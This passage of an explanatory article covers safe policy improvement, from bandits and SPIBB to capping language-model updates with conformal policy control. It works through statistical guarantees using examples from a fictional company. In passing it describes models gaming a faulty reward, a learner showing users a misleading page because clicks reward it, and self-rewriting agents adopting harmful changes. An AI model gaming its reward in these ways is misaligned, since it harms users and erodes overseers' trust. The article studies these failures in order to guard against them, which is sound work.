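The permitted loss ζ is an amount of value, whereas the risk tolerance α is a share of the baseline's value. In the earlier example with three visits per episode, α = 0.1 corresponds to ζ = 0.15. The permitted loss also applies only to the policy that the company will run from now on, so there is no running total or budget. An online learner with α = 0 can never try an unknown arm, but ζ can be zero here because a baseline that varies its choices may already have tried that arm many times. An algorithm can always meet the requirement by returning the baseline, so its practical value depends on how much data it needs before it can return something better.

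### Weighting the record

Suppose Zonlex's current strategy shows the default page to 80% of visitors, the good page to 10% and a weak page to 10%. The pages have mean rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, so the strategy earns an average of 0.5 per visitor. A candidate policy that swaps the shares of the default and good pages would earn 0.57, but Zonlex doesn't know this and wants to find out without running the policy.

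Importance weighting, or importance sampling, is the method COPTIMIST uses during learning. It multiplies each recorded reward by the candidate's probability of the recorded action, divided by the baseline's. A visitor to the good page counts 0.8/0.1 = 8 times, a visitor to the default page counts 1/8, and a visitor to the weak page counts once. If 1,000 recorded visitors clicked exactly in line with the true means, there were 400 clicks on the default page, 60 on the good one and 40 on the weak one. The estimate is then

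(400 × 1/8 + 60 × 8 + 40 × 1)/1,000 = 0.57.

The method is right on average, but this estimate is noisy because most of it comes from 60 clicks that each count eightfold. The standard error is about 0.06, so the approximate 95% lower bound is 0.47. That is below the baseline's 0.5, so Zonlex should reject the candidate for now. The bound would pass 0.5 after about 2,000 visitors. Running the candidate itself would get the bound past 0.5 after about 135 visitors, but would expose them to the risk that it is worse than the baseline.

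The weight of an episode with several visits is the product of the visits' weights. The table shows the result if the pages do not affect later visits and the candidate stays the same.

| Visits per episode | Largest possible weight | Variance of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 512 | 275 |
| 10 | 1.1 billion | 137 million |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ |

Each extra visit in an episode multiplies the variance by about 6.5, and the data needed for a given precision grows at a similar rate. Most recorded episodes also come to have almost no effect on the estimate. A typical episode of 20 visits, with 16 to the default page and two to each of the others, has a weight of less than a trillionth.

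### A usable lower bound

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how loose standard bounds can be with such weights. They recorded 100,000 episodes of 20 steps in a simulation of a car climbing a hill. A weighted return could reach about 2.5 billion, but the largest observed was 316 and the average 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the largest possible value, so it gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that cannot be negative.

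To fix this, they cap every weighted return before averaging. A cap can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. A cap that is too low removes too much of the value, and one that is too high makes the bound loose again. They therefore use a twentieth of the data to choose the cap and the rest to compute the bound. For the car, the best cap was around 100, and the lower bound rose to 0.154.

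They also tested an advertising policy in a simulator built from a large company's website data. The existing policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per 20-step episode and the new one 0.086, or 12% more. The method needed two million episodes to establish with 95% confidence that the new policy was better at all. Collecting that much data was feasible for a site with several hundred thousand visitors a day, but few hospitals could do it.

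### Searching for a candidate without fooling the test

A company usually has to find a candidate as well as test it. A search may test thousands of candidates on the same data, and the tests' failure probabilities add up. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) avoids this by splitting the data. Its algorithm uses a fifth of the episodes to find one promising candidate and tests only that candidate on the rest. If the lower bound does not reach the required value, the algorithm reports no solution and the baseline stays in use.

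With the capped bound, the algorithm needed 900 episodes before it could improve the simulated car's policy. Limiting how far the candidate could move from the baseline reduced this to 400. Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. A version that used bootstrapping and kept collecting data with each improved policy could make improvements after as few as 50 episodes. Bootstrap bounds are only approximately valid, but fewer than 0.6% of the accepted policies in the car task performed worse than required, well below the permitted 5%. The required performance was an estimate of the baseline's performance, and the test did not account for error in that estimate.

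A company that repeats this process every month also has to account for the number of tests it runs. The original paper stated that the chance of ever accepting a bad policy was at most 2δ, however many rounds it ran. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ for k rounds. At δ = 5%, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in ten rounds could be as high as 50%.

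Some recent methods avoid weights or soften the all-or-nothing test. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which addresses a separately measured cost, proposes selecting whole recorded episodes that were safe and training a policy to imitate them. This works only if the record contains such episodes, which made up 9% to 52% of the data in the paper's benchmarks. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies single choices between two treatments. Its algorithm looks for several policies that perform almost equally well on the data and can use a default for patients on whom these policies disagree. A company can then adopt the part of a new policy that the data support and keep its baseline for the rest.

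### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) applies this principle to problems where actions affect later situations. Its algorithm, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in each state in the recorded data. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action in that state. Among the actions that meet the threshold, the one with the highest estimated value, including its effect on later rewards, gets all the remaining probability.

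One example is a state with Zonlex's three pages, a record of 100 visits and N = 10. By chance, six of the eight visitors to the weak page clicked.

| Page | Baseline | Visits | Observed average | True mean | Ordinary learner | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 80% | 80 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Good | 10% | 12 | 0.58 | 0.6 | 0% | 90% |
| Weak | 10% | 8 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 100% | 10% |

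An ordinary learner picks the page with the highest observed average, so it always shows the weak page and earns 0.4 per visitor. SPIBB earns 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, compared with 0.5 for the baseline. The weak page contributes 0.04 to both policies, so overestimating its value cannot make the new policy worse than the baseline.

SPIBB must keep the baseline's probability for a rarely recorded action, even if the action looks terrible. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may lower this probability but not raise it. The variant was usually safer and better in their experiments, but it has no proven guarantee. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) presents another variant, which replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual shift away from the baseline. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues note in *More for Less* (2023) that the soft variant's guarantee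 depends on an assumption that rarely holds.

### How much data the guarantee demands

In the example, 12 visits were enough for SPIBB to rely on the good page. The proof requires far more. Wienhöft and colleagues give the threshold as

N = 32 Vmax²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2SA·2^S/δ),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and Vmax the largest possible value of a policy. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, so that 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter.

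Take the earlier example of a regular customer who is satisfied, keen or annoyed and can see three different pages. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, Vmax is 10. The default page earns 0.5 per visit from a satisfied customer, for a discounted value of 5. A loss of 10% is therefore ζ = 0.5, and δ = 5% gives

N = 32 × 100/(0.25 × 0.01) × ln(2,880) ≈ 10.2 million.

Zonlex would need about ten million records of a page in a given state before SPIBB could change how often it shows that page in that state. With a permitted loss of 1%, it would need a billion.

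The formula has an advantage over importance weighting for long episodes. If the number of steps that matter and Vmax both double, N is multiplied by 16. In the weighting example, going from 10 to 20 visits multiplied the variance by more than 100 million. However, importance weighting doesn't need a list of states or a model of how one state leads to another.

Laroche and colleagues set N by hand in their experiments, usually between 5 and 20. One task was a grid of 25 squares where the baseline earned 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 datasets and looked at the worst 1% of results. An ordinary learner often produced disastrous policies even from large datasets, because it relied on estimates for actions that appeared only once or twice in the data. With N = 20, SPIBB stayed safe and came close to the best policy when it had enough data.

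These results are good evidence that copying the baseline works, but the theorem is too weak to explain them. For N = 20 and δ = 5%, its formula limits the loss on this grid to about 128, while the most that can be lost relative to the baseline is 0.4. Anyone who uses SPIBB with such a threshold is relying on experience with similar problems, and the theorem's δ does not measure their risk.

### Getting more from the same record

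The factor 2^S, which allows for an action leading to any combination of states, accounts for part of the required number of records. Wienhöft and colleagues removed this factor by treating each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the action led to the first state and, if not, whether it led to the second. The algorithm stays the same, but the required number of records grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. For 100 states, four actions, Vmax = 1, γ = 0.95 and ζ = δ = 0.1, N falls from about 100 million to 21 million. An even tighter calculation leaves N above ten million, which they call infeasible in practice.

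Knowledge of the problem can help more. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) covers cases where several actions share the same unknown probabilities. On a frozen lake, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. If a robot has made 20 moves on each of ten squares, the method uses all 200 moves to estimate that chance, instead of estimating it separately for each square from 20 moves.

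A second technique rules out actions before using any data. It removes an action if the best result that action could lead to is lower than the worst result the agent would face if it acted well, since no optimal policy uses such an action.

Engelen and colleagues tested both techniques on five simulated tasks, with 1,024 runs for each. Sharing counts cut the data needed more than 100-fold in a gridworld and in rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions gave a similar gain in some tasks and none in others. However, when counts are shared, a wrong estimate affects every action that shares it. At N = 200, the worst runs in three tasks fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. In rock-paper-scissors, raising N to 1,000 reduced these losses and kept most of the gain. All losses stayed within the permitted ζ, but this is only weakly reassuring because ζ was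 about 2,895 in a simulated taxi task.

### Removing risky actions

SPIBB returns to the baseline when it lacks data, so it also keeps any dangerous actions the baseline takes. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield computed from the recorded data. The user must specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The algorithm then computes a confidence interval for each transition probability and calculates the worst-case risk that an action leads to an unsafe state before the agent reaches its target. The shield removes every action whose risk exceeds a limit from both the baseline and the new policy.

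Experiments on four tasks compared shielded and unshielded methods, with 1,000 runs per experiment. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. With plenty of data, the two approaches usually performed similarly.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. With 100 records of an action and an error probability of 0.01% per transition, the confidence range extends about 22 percentage points on either side of the estimate. A shield with a 20% limit might therefore reject an action that had never led to danger. If it rejects every action in a state, the software keeps those with the lowest estimated risk, and the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee is most likely to be lost in this way with small datasets,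 where the shield helped most.

The limit also applies to each decision separately, regardless of risks already taken. The shield allows an action with a 19% risk of disaster if the agent could behave safely afterwards. If the agent returns to the same state and takes that action ten times, the total risk is 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or about 88%.

### From tables to neural networks

Counting visits to each state doesn't work when states are images, because the same image may never appear twice. In a simulated helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues also counted visits to similar states, and their neural-network version of SPIBB improved on the baseline while an ordinary learner did much worse. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) doesn't use counts. Its agent keeps collecting data, so it no longer checks a policy entirely in advance, but it uses the same kind of guarantee to limit each update.

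The agent learns a model of its environment from its current policy's experience. The theory requires the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one to stay between 2 − C and C, for some C between 1 and 2. If C is 1.2, an action with a probability of 10% must stay between 8% and 12%. The new policy therefore mostly visits situations where the model has data. Related methods limit how far a generative model may depart from a safe one.

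In this theory, ζ depends on the model's average prediction errors and on how much the policy changes. The main result requires the largest ratio of an action's new probability to its old one to be below 1/γ. At γ = 0.99, an action with a probability of 10% could rise to at most 10.1% in one update. Even within this limit, small errors add up. For example, ζ is about 30 if episodes last 100 steps on average, the largest ratio is 1.005, and the model predicts the next state perfectly but its predicted rewards are off by 0.001 on average.

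The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, discourages large changes in the policy but does not forbid them. Delgrange and colleagues tested it on 57 Atari games, made less predictable by repeating the agent's previous action 30% of the time. It scored higher overall than PPO, a standard learning method, and than a version of PPO with a similar learned model but no such limit on the updates. It also predicted the games' next states more accurately.

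These are good results for a learning algorithm, but the scores do not show how often an update made the policy worse, which is what a safety guarantee is about. Each update is also compared only with the policy just before it and may be worse by up to ζ, so a hundred updates could leave the agent 100ζ below where it started.

### Actions the baseline never took

The record contains no evidence of what an action does if the baseline never took it. Suppose Zonlex has always shown every visitor the default page. Under importance weighting, a candidate that always shows a new page has an estimated value of zero, because no recorded visit matches it. Thomas and colleagues showed that, if returns cannot be negative, such an estimate is too low on average and the lower bound remains valid. The test rejects the candidate, however good it is. SPIBB would not show the new page either, because it copies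 the baseline's probability of showing it, which is zero.

Rare actions cause a milder version of this problem. If the baseline shows a page to 1% of visitors, Zonlex needs about a billion visits in the same state to collect the ten million records in the SPIBB calculation. Sequences of rare actions are even less common. If the baseline chooses independently on each visit, it shows that page three times in a row in only one episode in a million, so the records may contain no data on a policy that always does so.

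A learned model can hide gaps in the data because it makes predictions even where it has little data. Delgrange and colleagues give an example in which the baseline almost never enters one region of the environment. The model's average error is tiny because the region hardly appears in the data, but the model predicts a reward of 20 there when the true reward is negative. A planner that relies on the model goes straight to that region. Finding out what is there requires exploring it, with the risks and budgets of online learning.

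## How is the idea applied to language models and other generative models?

Developers of language models often have a trusted model in service and a newly trained one that may be better or unsafe. Each model is a policy that assigns a probability to every possible answer, with the prompt as the situation and the complete answer as the action. The same holds for models that generate protein sequences or other designs. Whoever is responsible for the service sets a loss limit, for example that at most 5% of answers may contain a false claim. The developers must then decide how much of the new model's behavior they can adopt.

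### Penalties on divergence

The usual safeguard works during training. Developers reward the new model for good answers and penalize it for moving away from the old one, so that it maximizes

average reward − c × KL(new, old).

The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of ln(new probability/old probability). It is zero if the two models are identical. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), developers often adjust the weight c during training to keep the divergence near a target.

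Neither c nor the target corresponds to a rate of harm. Suppose a trusted model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time. A policy that gives each answer half the time has a divergence of 0.51 from the trusted model. If both answers break a safety rule 2% of the time, so does the policy. If A's rate stays at 2% but B breaks the rule 90% of the time, the policy breaks it 46% of the time, and the divergence is still 0.51.

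Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, uses the KL divergence to limit added risk to at most √(KL/2) for losses between 0 and 1. But this limit has to cover the worst case, in which every change in behavior does harm. If B breaks the rule 30% of the time and the loss limit is 20%, a policy could safely give B in 64% of cases, but a developer relying on Pinsker's inequality would have to stop at about 20%.

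Experiments on training with human feedback also suggest that the penalty is a crude safeguard. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that it worked much like stopping training early, in that the model's true quality at a given divergence was the same with or without it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the penalty controls how far a model moves but not in which direction. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge", since a faulty reward remains faulty however little the model moves.

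*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in future systems, the penalty may not reliably control a very capable new model if the old model is only a prediction of how a trusted agent would act.

To keep losses within a stated limit using a penalty, developers would have to try several values of c and measure how much harm each resulting model does.

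### Capping the probability ratio

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, avoid this trial and error by using data from the trusted model alone. The name refers to conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use past cases to set a threshold with a guarantee for the next case. Their method, CPC, starts after training and takes these steps:

1. It collects answers from the trusted model and records which of them broke the rule.
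2. For a given cap β, it replaces the new model's probability of each answer with the smaller of that probability and β times the old one. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
3. It estimates the risk of this capped policy by importance weighting the trusted model's records. It adds one imaginary record with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss, to allow for the unknown next answer.
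4. It starts with a β so small that the capped policy equals the trusted model, and raises β until the estimate exceeds the loss limit. It keeps the last β that passed.
5. It draws answers from the capped policy by rejection sampling, which means proposing answers and discarding some of them.

The table shows the true risk in the example if A breaks the rule 2% of the time and B 30% of the time.

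| Cap β | Share of A | Share of B | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (trusted model) | 90% | 10% | 0.048 |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 0.113 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.160 |
| 4 | 33% | 67% | 0.207 |
| 8 (new model) | 20% | 80% | 0.244 |

At β = 2, each answer has a capped value of 0.2, so the mix is even. A loss limit of 0.2 allows this mix but rules out β = 4. With access to the true rates, CPC could raise β to 3.6.

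In practice it has to estimate them. Suppose the records contain 900 uses of A with 18 violations and 100 uses of B with 30 violations. At β = 2, each record of A counts 0.56 times and each record of B counts five times, so the weighted violations come to 160 out of 1,000. Adding the imaginary record raises the estimate to 165/1,005, or 0.164. With these records, the search ends at β = 3.33. With a tenth as many records in the same proportions, it would end at β = 2.

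CPC starts from the safest cap and ignores all caps beyond the first failure, even if the estimated risk later falls below the limit again. This protects against lucky estimates, because a developer who instead tested many caps and picked the largest one that looked safe would favor caps whose risk the data happened to understate.

To answer a prompt at β = 2, the system can draw candidates from the new model, accept A every time and accept B with probability 2 × 0.1/0.8, or 25%. This takes 2.5 candidates per answer on average. Drawing from the trusted model instead produces the same mix of answers but takes five candidates on average. If the manager changes the loss limit, the system only has to search for β again, without retraining a model.

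Long answers could make this slow, because small differences in token probability multiply. If the new model makes every token (a word or part of a word) in a 200-token answer 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times more likely. At β = 10, the system would accept that answer only about once in every 1,700 times it was drawn.

### What the theorem promises

The theorem behind CPC assumes that the trusted model already meets the loss limit, that losses lie between 0 and a known maximum B, and that any answer one policy can give is possible under the others. It also assumes that at least one cap passes the test. The average loss of the deployed policy is then at most

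limit + max(limit, B − limit) × ε,

where ε measures how unstable the choice of β is. It is the average relative change in β when one record takes the place of another.

The instability term can be significant. With a limit of 0.2 and B = 1, an ε of 5% raises the bound to 0.24, just below the new model's own risk of 0.244. In the example with 1,000 records, one more violation among the 100 uses of B would lower β from 3.33 to 3.05. Most other single-record changes have less effect, and β becomes more stable with more data.

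The practical algorithm also differs from the theorem. After several rounds of improvement, the records come from a series of policies, and the exact weights require summing over every possible order of the records. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all records as draws from one mixture of the past policies. They also use the largest weight found in a sample, which can miss a rare answer with a larger weight.

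The bound applies to an average over prompts and possible sets of records. Like the average version of the conservative constraint, it therefore allows some sets of records to lead to a very unsafe policy. It also allows responses to a few prompts to become much more dangerous if responses to most prompts become safer.

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) raises the same objection to limiting how much further training may weaken a model's safe responses on average. An average increase of 0.1 in the loss on these responses could come from an increase of 1 on a tenth of the examples, which would cut the probability of each of those safe responses by almost two-thirds. The paper therefore requires the increase to stay below a threshold on most examples.

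*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) offers a high-probability guarantee instead. Its algorithm splits the data as Thomas and colleagues did, and returns no model if the upper bound on the candidate's average harmfulness is too high. CPC gives a weaker guarantee, but it can still use such a candidate by mixing in more of the trusted model's behavior.

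CPC also enforces a loss limit instead of a conservative constraint. In the example, the trusted model breaks the rule 4.8% of the time, and a limit of 0.2 allows the deployed policy to break it up to 20% of the time, about four times as often. The limit does not apply to reward, so the deployed policy could also be less helpful than the trusted model.

A developer could get closer to a conservative constraint by defining the loss as 1 minus the reward. For a baseline with a mean reward of 0.5 and a risk tolerance of 0.1, the loss limit would be 0.55, so CPC would keep the average reward at 0.45 or more, apart from the instability term. As with the stage-wise constraint, earlier gains could not offset later shortfalls.

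### Medical answers, data selection and sequence design

In their medical experiment, Prinster and colleagues used a related procedure that removes doubtful claims from an answer, rather than mixing two models. It keeps only claims whose confidence score reaches a threshold, and limits the average share of false claims among those it keeps. The answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which had responded to about 4,850 medical questions. GPT-4o split the answers into single claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo then labeled each claim true or false by comparing it with a reference answer.

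CPC extends conformal risk control, which requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The share of false claims doesn't meet this requirement. If an answer contains three true claims and one false claim with a high score, deleting two of the true ones raises the false share from 25% to 50%. CPC therefore starts from the strictest threshold and relaxes it until the estimate exceeds the limit.

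Prinster and colleagues tested 20 limits on the share of false claims, between 0.5% and 10%, on 25 random splits of the data. The average share stayed at or below every limit, and the procedure kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, often many more. The proof assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the threshold, but the share of false claims jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim. The evidence for this use is therefore mainly experimental, and it depends on GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels being right.

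The other experiments did use the cap β. In one, a statistical model chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. It tended to choose records it was uncertain about, which an artificial rule often marked as infeasible. CPC kept the rate of infeasible choices at the 0.2 limit while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without CPC. The test design favors this result, because infeasible records had noisier labels.

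In the sequence experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed changes to sequences of 32 symbols. The task imitates protein design, where many sequences cannot be produced. The researchers trained the trusted model on examples of improvements, then updated it over 20 rounds with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. DPO includes a penalty on divergence, and they set its weight to 0.1. Even with this penalty, more than 80% of the proposed sequences were soon infeasible, which illustrates how little the penalty's weight indicates about risk.

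CPC controlled the share of infeasible sequences across a range of limits while the sequences still improved. With limits above 0.6, the final results were slightly better than without CPC, probably because the model wasted fewer trials on infeasible sequences. These limits are loose, however, since they allow more than half of the proposals to be infeasible.

A fourth experiment compared CPC with a standard method for optimizing under an unknown constraint. The researchers ran the standard method at three levels of randomness in choosing the next trial, and its violation rate was well above the limit of 0.4 at every level. Adding CPC kept the rate below 0.4 each time and led to equally good or better solutions. These results support CPC on small problems, but none comes from a language model of the size that companies deploy.

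### Choosing between two models

CPC needs the probability of each answer under both models, which many commercial services do not reveal. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) needs only a score for each available answer. It combines a Primary model, which is cheaper or more helpful, with a Guardian, which is more accurate or more cautious. The Guardian can also be a human expert.

The Primary scores all the answers, and the system keeps those within a margin λ of the highest score. If only one answer remains, the system uses it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses from the remaining answers. With scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, a margin of 0.1 keeps only the top answer, while a margin of 0.3 keeps the top two, and the Guardian chooses between them.

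The system sets the margin λ using a few hundred past cases. The loss in each case is how far the best remaining answer falls short of the best answer overall, according to the Guardian's scores. A larger margin never increases this loss, so ordinary conformal risk control applies and the guarantee has no instability term. The guarantee holds only on average. With 400 cases, a limit of 0.05 and losses of either 0 or 1, the system picks the smallest margin that gives a loss in at most 19 cases.

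Overman and Bayati tested this on 684 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The Primary was GPT-4.1 nano and the Guardian was the larger GPT-4.1. They counted a loss whenever the system dropped a correct answer that the Guardian would have chosen. The results are averages over 30 random splits. The last column compares the system with a random choice between the models at the same cost.

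| Loss limit | Accuracy | Points below Guardian | Cost per 1,000 questions | Points above random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian alone | 83.3% | 0 | $0.62 | – |
| 0.05 | 80.6% | 2.7 | $0.52 | 1.6 |
| 0.10 | 76.6% | 6.7 | $0.41 | 3.1 |
| 0.15 | 71.4% | 11.9 | $0.30 | 2.9 |
| 0.20 | 67.2% | 16.1 | $0.23 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 62.1% | 21.2 | $0.19 | −1.1 |
| Primary alone | 55.9% | 27.4 | $0.03 | – |

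Accuracy stayed within every limit, but the advantage over random choice was modest. This limit is closer to a conservative constraint than CPC's limit is, because it bounds the loss relative to a trusted model. To keep 90% of the Guardian's accuracy on average, a company would set the limit to about 0.083.

A second test used 3,552 prompts, each with two replies. Human annotators had rated one reply as more helpful and the other as safer. GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness, and the Guardian always picked the safer reply. The test set limits from 0.1 to 0.6 on average excess harm, measured on a severity scale from 0 to 3. The system stayed within each limit and chose helpful replies more often than a random mix did. But this Guardian used the annotators' safety ratings, so it could not make a mistake. The system also needs a fixed list of answers, and Overman and Bayati note that free text would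 require specially designed loss functions.

### Testing an update against its predecessor

Several papers from 2026 compare an updated model with the one it would replace. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) divide the inputs into slices, such as languages or customer groups. They release the update only if a lower confidence bound shows that, on every slice, it is at most a set tolerance worse than the old model. Otherwise they keep the old model in service.

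A common alternative is to release an update unless a test detects harm. Noisier data make this rule easier to pass, because harm is harder to detect. In a simulation with 32 slices and 512 examples per slice, the update was 2.2 points worse on one slice, just beyond the tolerance of 2 points. The update passed this rule in 99.7% of trials, but passed the test based on lower bounds in 2.6%.

This safety requires a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on small networks that recognize handwritten digits, and it kept the old model in every run, even in a version where further training had raised average accuracy. They had only 35 to 37 test examples per digit. With their tolerance of 3 points and a failure probability of 5%, their formula requires about 6,700 examples per slice if the two models score equally well. As with DeepSPI's updates, the permitted losses can also add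 up over many releases, unless the company compares every release with a fixed reference.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) reduces labeling by checking only the inputs on which the two models disagree. If they disagree on less than 1% of inputs and each disagreement changes the score by at most 1, the update cannot lower the average score by more than one percentage point, and no labels are needed to show this. This works for updates that change few decisions, but a useful update may be meant to change many.

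*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) asks developers to declare before training which inputs an update should affect, such as medical questions. It counts every changed decision on other inputs as leakage and tests whether leakage stays below a limit. The test needs no labels because it only compares the model's decisions before and after the update.

The experiments trained updates for models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly using multiple-choice questions. With ordinary fine-tuning for a new subject or policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared region. One medical update changed 9.9% of decisions outside its region but raised accuracy there by 1.1 points, so a test of average accuracy would have missed the change. Across 256 trained variants, leakage (changes to decisions outside the region) closely followed the KL divergence from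 the old model on inputs outside the region, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Divergence is thus a good guide to how much a model's decisions change, but not to whether the changes are harmful.

The remedy is to train the new model to also reproduce the old model's decisions on unlabeled prompts, much as SPIBB copies the baseline where data are scarce. Several kinds of update could then pass a 5% leakage limit with a few hundred to a few thousand samples. No update passed in open-ended chat, where even the unchanged model gave substantially different answers to 11% to 21% of prompts when they were processed in different batches. The certificate counts beneficial changes as leakage and does not cover harm inside the declared region.

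Repeated updates make all these tests less reliable. Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer who tests 100 harmful candidates on the same data and releases any that pass. When each test was allowed a 5% chance of passing a harmful model, the developer released one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

The problem is especially serious for AI agents that repeatedly rewrite themselves. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) points out that an ordinary acceptance test loses its guarantee if the agent picks the best of several candidates before testing or reuses test questions in later generations. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) corrects for reused data and limits the expected share of accepted versions that should have been rejected. The agent may still adopt some harmful changes, so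 its developers would need a separate limit on how far its performance can fall below the original version's.

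## What must be true for the guarantee to protect anyone?

Some conditions of the guarantee are mathematical, such as a correct linear model or a meaningful zero on the reward scale. A learner can still do harm when all of these are met, because the theorems limit only the loss of average reward, and only while their assumptions hold.

### The reward has to record the harm

In Wu and colleagues' example, the reward is money from clicks. Suppose one of Zonlex's alternative pages has a misleading headline. It earns 0.7 per visitor, but 5% of its visitors buy something they did not want, compared with 0.5% on the default page. At α = 0.1, each visitor to the misleading page adds 0.25 to the budget, five times as much as a visitor to the default. Because this page has the highest mean, a good algorithm eventually shows it to almost everyone. About 500 out of 10,000 visitors then make an unwanted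 purchase, instead of 50, and a faster learner reaches this result sooner.

The best reply is to measure the harm separately and limit it. If Zonlex allows unwanted purchases on at most 2% of visits, it can show the misleading page to at most a third of its visitors. But this works only if the company counts the purchases correctly. Suppose it counts complaints instead, and only one in five affected customers complains. The measured rates are then 0.1% for the default page and 1% for the misleading one, so a 2% limit would let Zonlex show the misleading page to everyone. Lowering the limit to 0.4% would correct for this, unless the misleading page also makes it harder to complain.

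Conformal policy control has the same weakness, because records that miss most of the harm make both the trusted model and the new one look safer than they are. Prinster and colleagues note that a developer who knows little about the trusted model's risk can set a loose limit, but that doing so also weakens the guarantee.

### The baseline has to remain the right standard

In Zonlex's records, the default page earns 0.5 per visitor, so the required average is 0.45. If the default would earn 0.7 during the holiday season, the requirement should rise to 0.63. A learner that still uses the old figure may earn 36% less than the default would. If demand falls and the default earns only 0.4, even showing the default page uses up the budget, because 0.4 is below the required 0.45. The learner may then stop exploring just when a new page would help most. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints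 for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both problems for safety constraints in general, which can become unsafe or too strict as conditions change if designers fix them in advance.

Zonlex could keep measuring the default by showing it to a random 5% of visitors. Out of 10,000 visitors, 500 would see it, enough to estimate its current mean to within about 0.06 with 95% confidence. That would be enough to detect a rise from 0.5 to 0.7, but might not be enough to detect a rise to 0.55. The estimate would average over the whole period, so a change in the last week might hardly show.

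Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, try to forecast the change instead. Their algorithm, SPIN, uses importance weighting to estimate how a candidate policy would have performed in each past episode. It fits a curve to these estimates and extends the curve into the future, then does the same for the baseline. It adopts the candidate only if the lower bound on the candidate's future performance is above the upper bound on the baseline's.

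One test of SPIN used a simulated recommender system in which the user's interests change with the seasons. The permitted failure rate was 5%. The table shows how often each method adopted a policy worse than the baseline.

| Speed of change | None | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

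The ordinary safety test failed most often when change was slow, because estimates can look reliable enough to pass the test when they are already out of date. Fast change makes the data noisier, so there is too little evidence for a new policy and the test keeps the baseline. SPIN also improved on the baseline more than twice as much as the ordinary test did whenever conditions changed, but less when they did not.

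These results are strong evidence that slow change can be harmful, but SPIN assumes that performance follows a smooth trend without sudden jumps and that the agent's actions do not cause the change. Chandak and colleagues show why limiting how fast the environment itself changes would not be enough. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, shifting the transition probabilities by a total of 0.001 between episodes could change a policy's value by 9.9, out of a maximum of 100.

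### How much change a guarantee can tolerate

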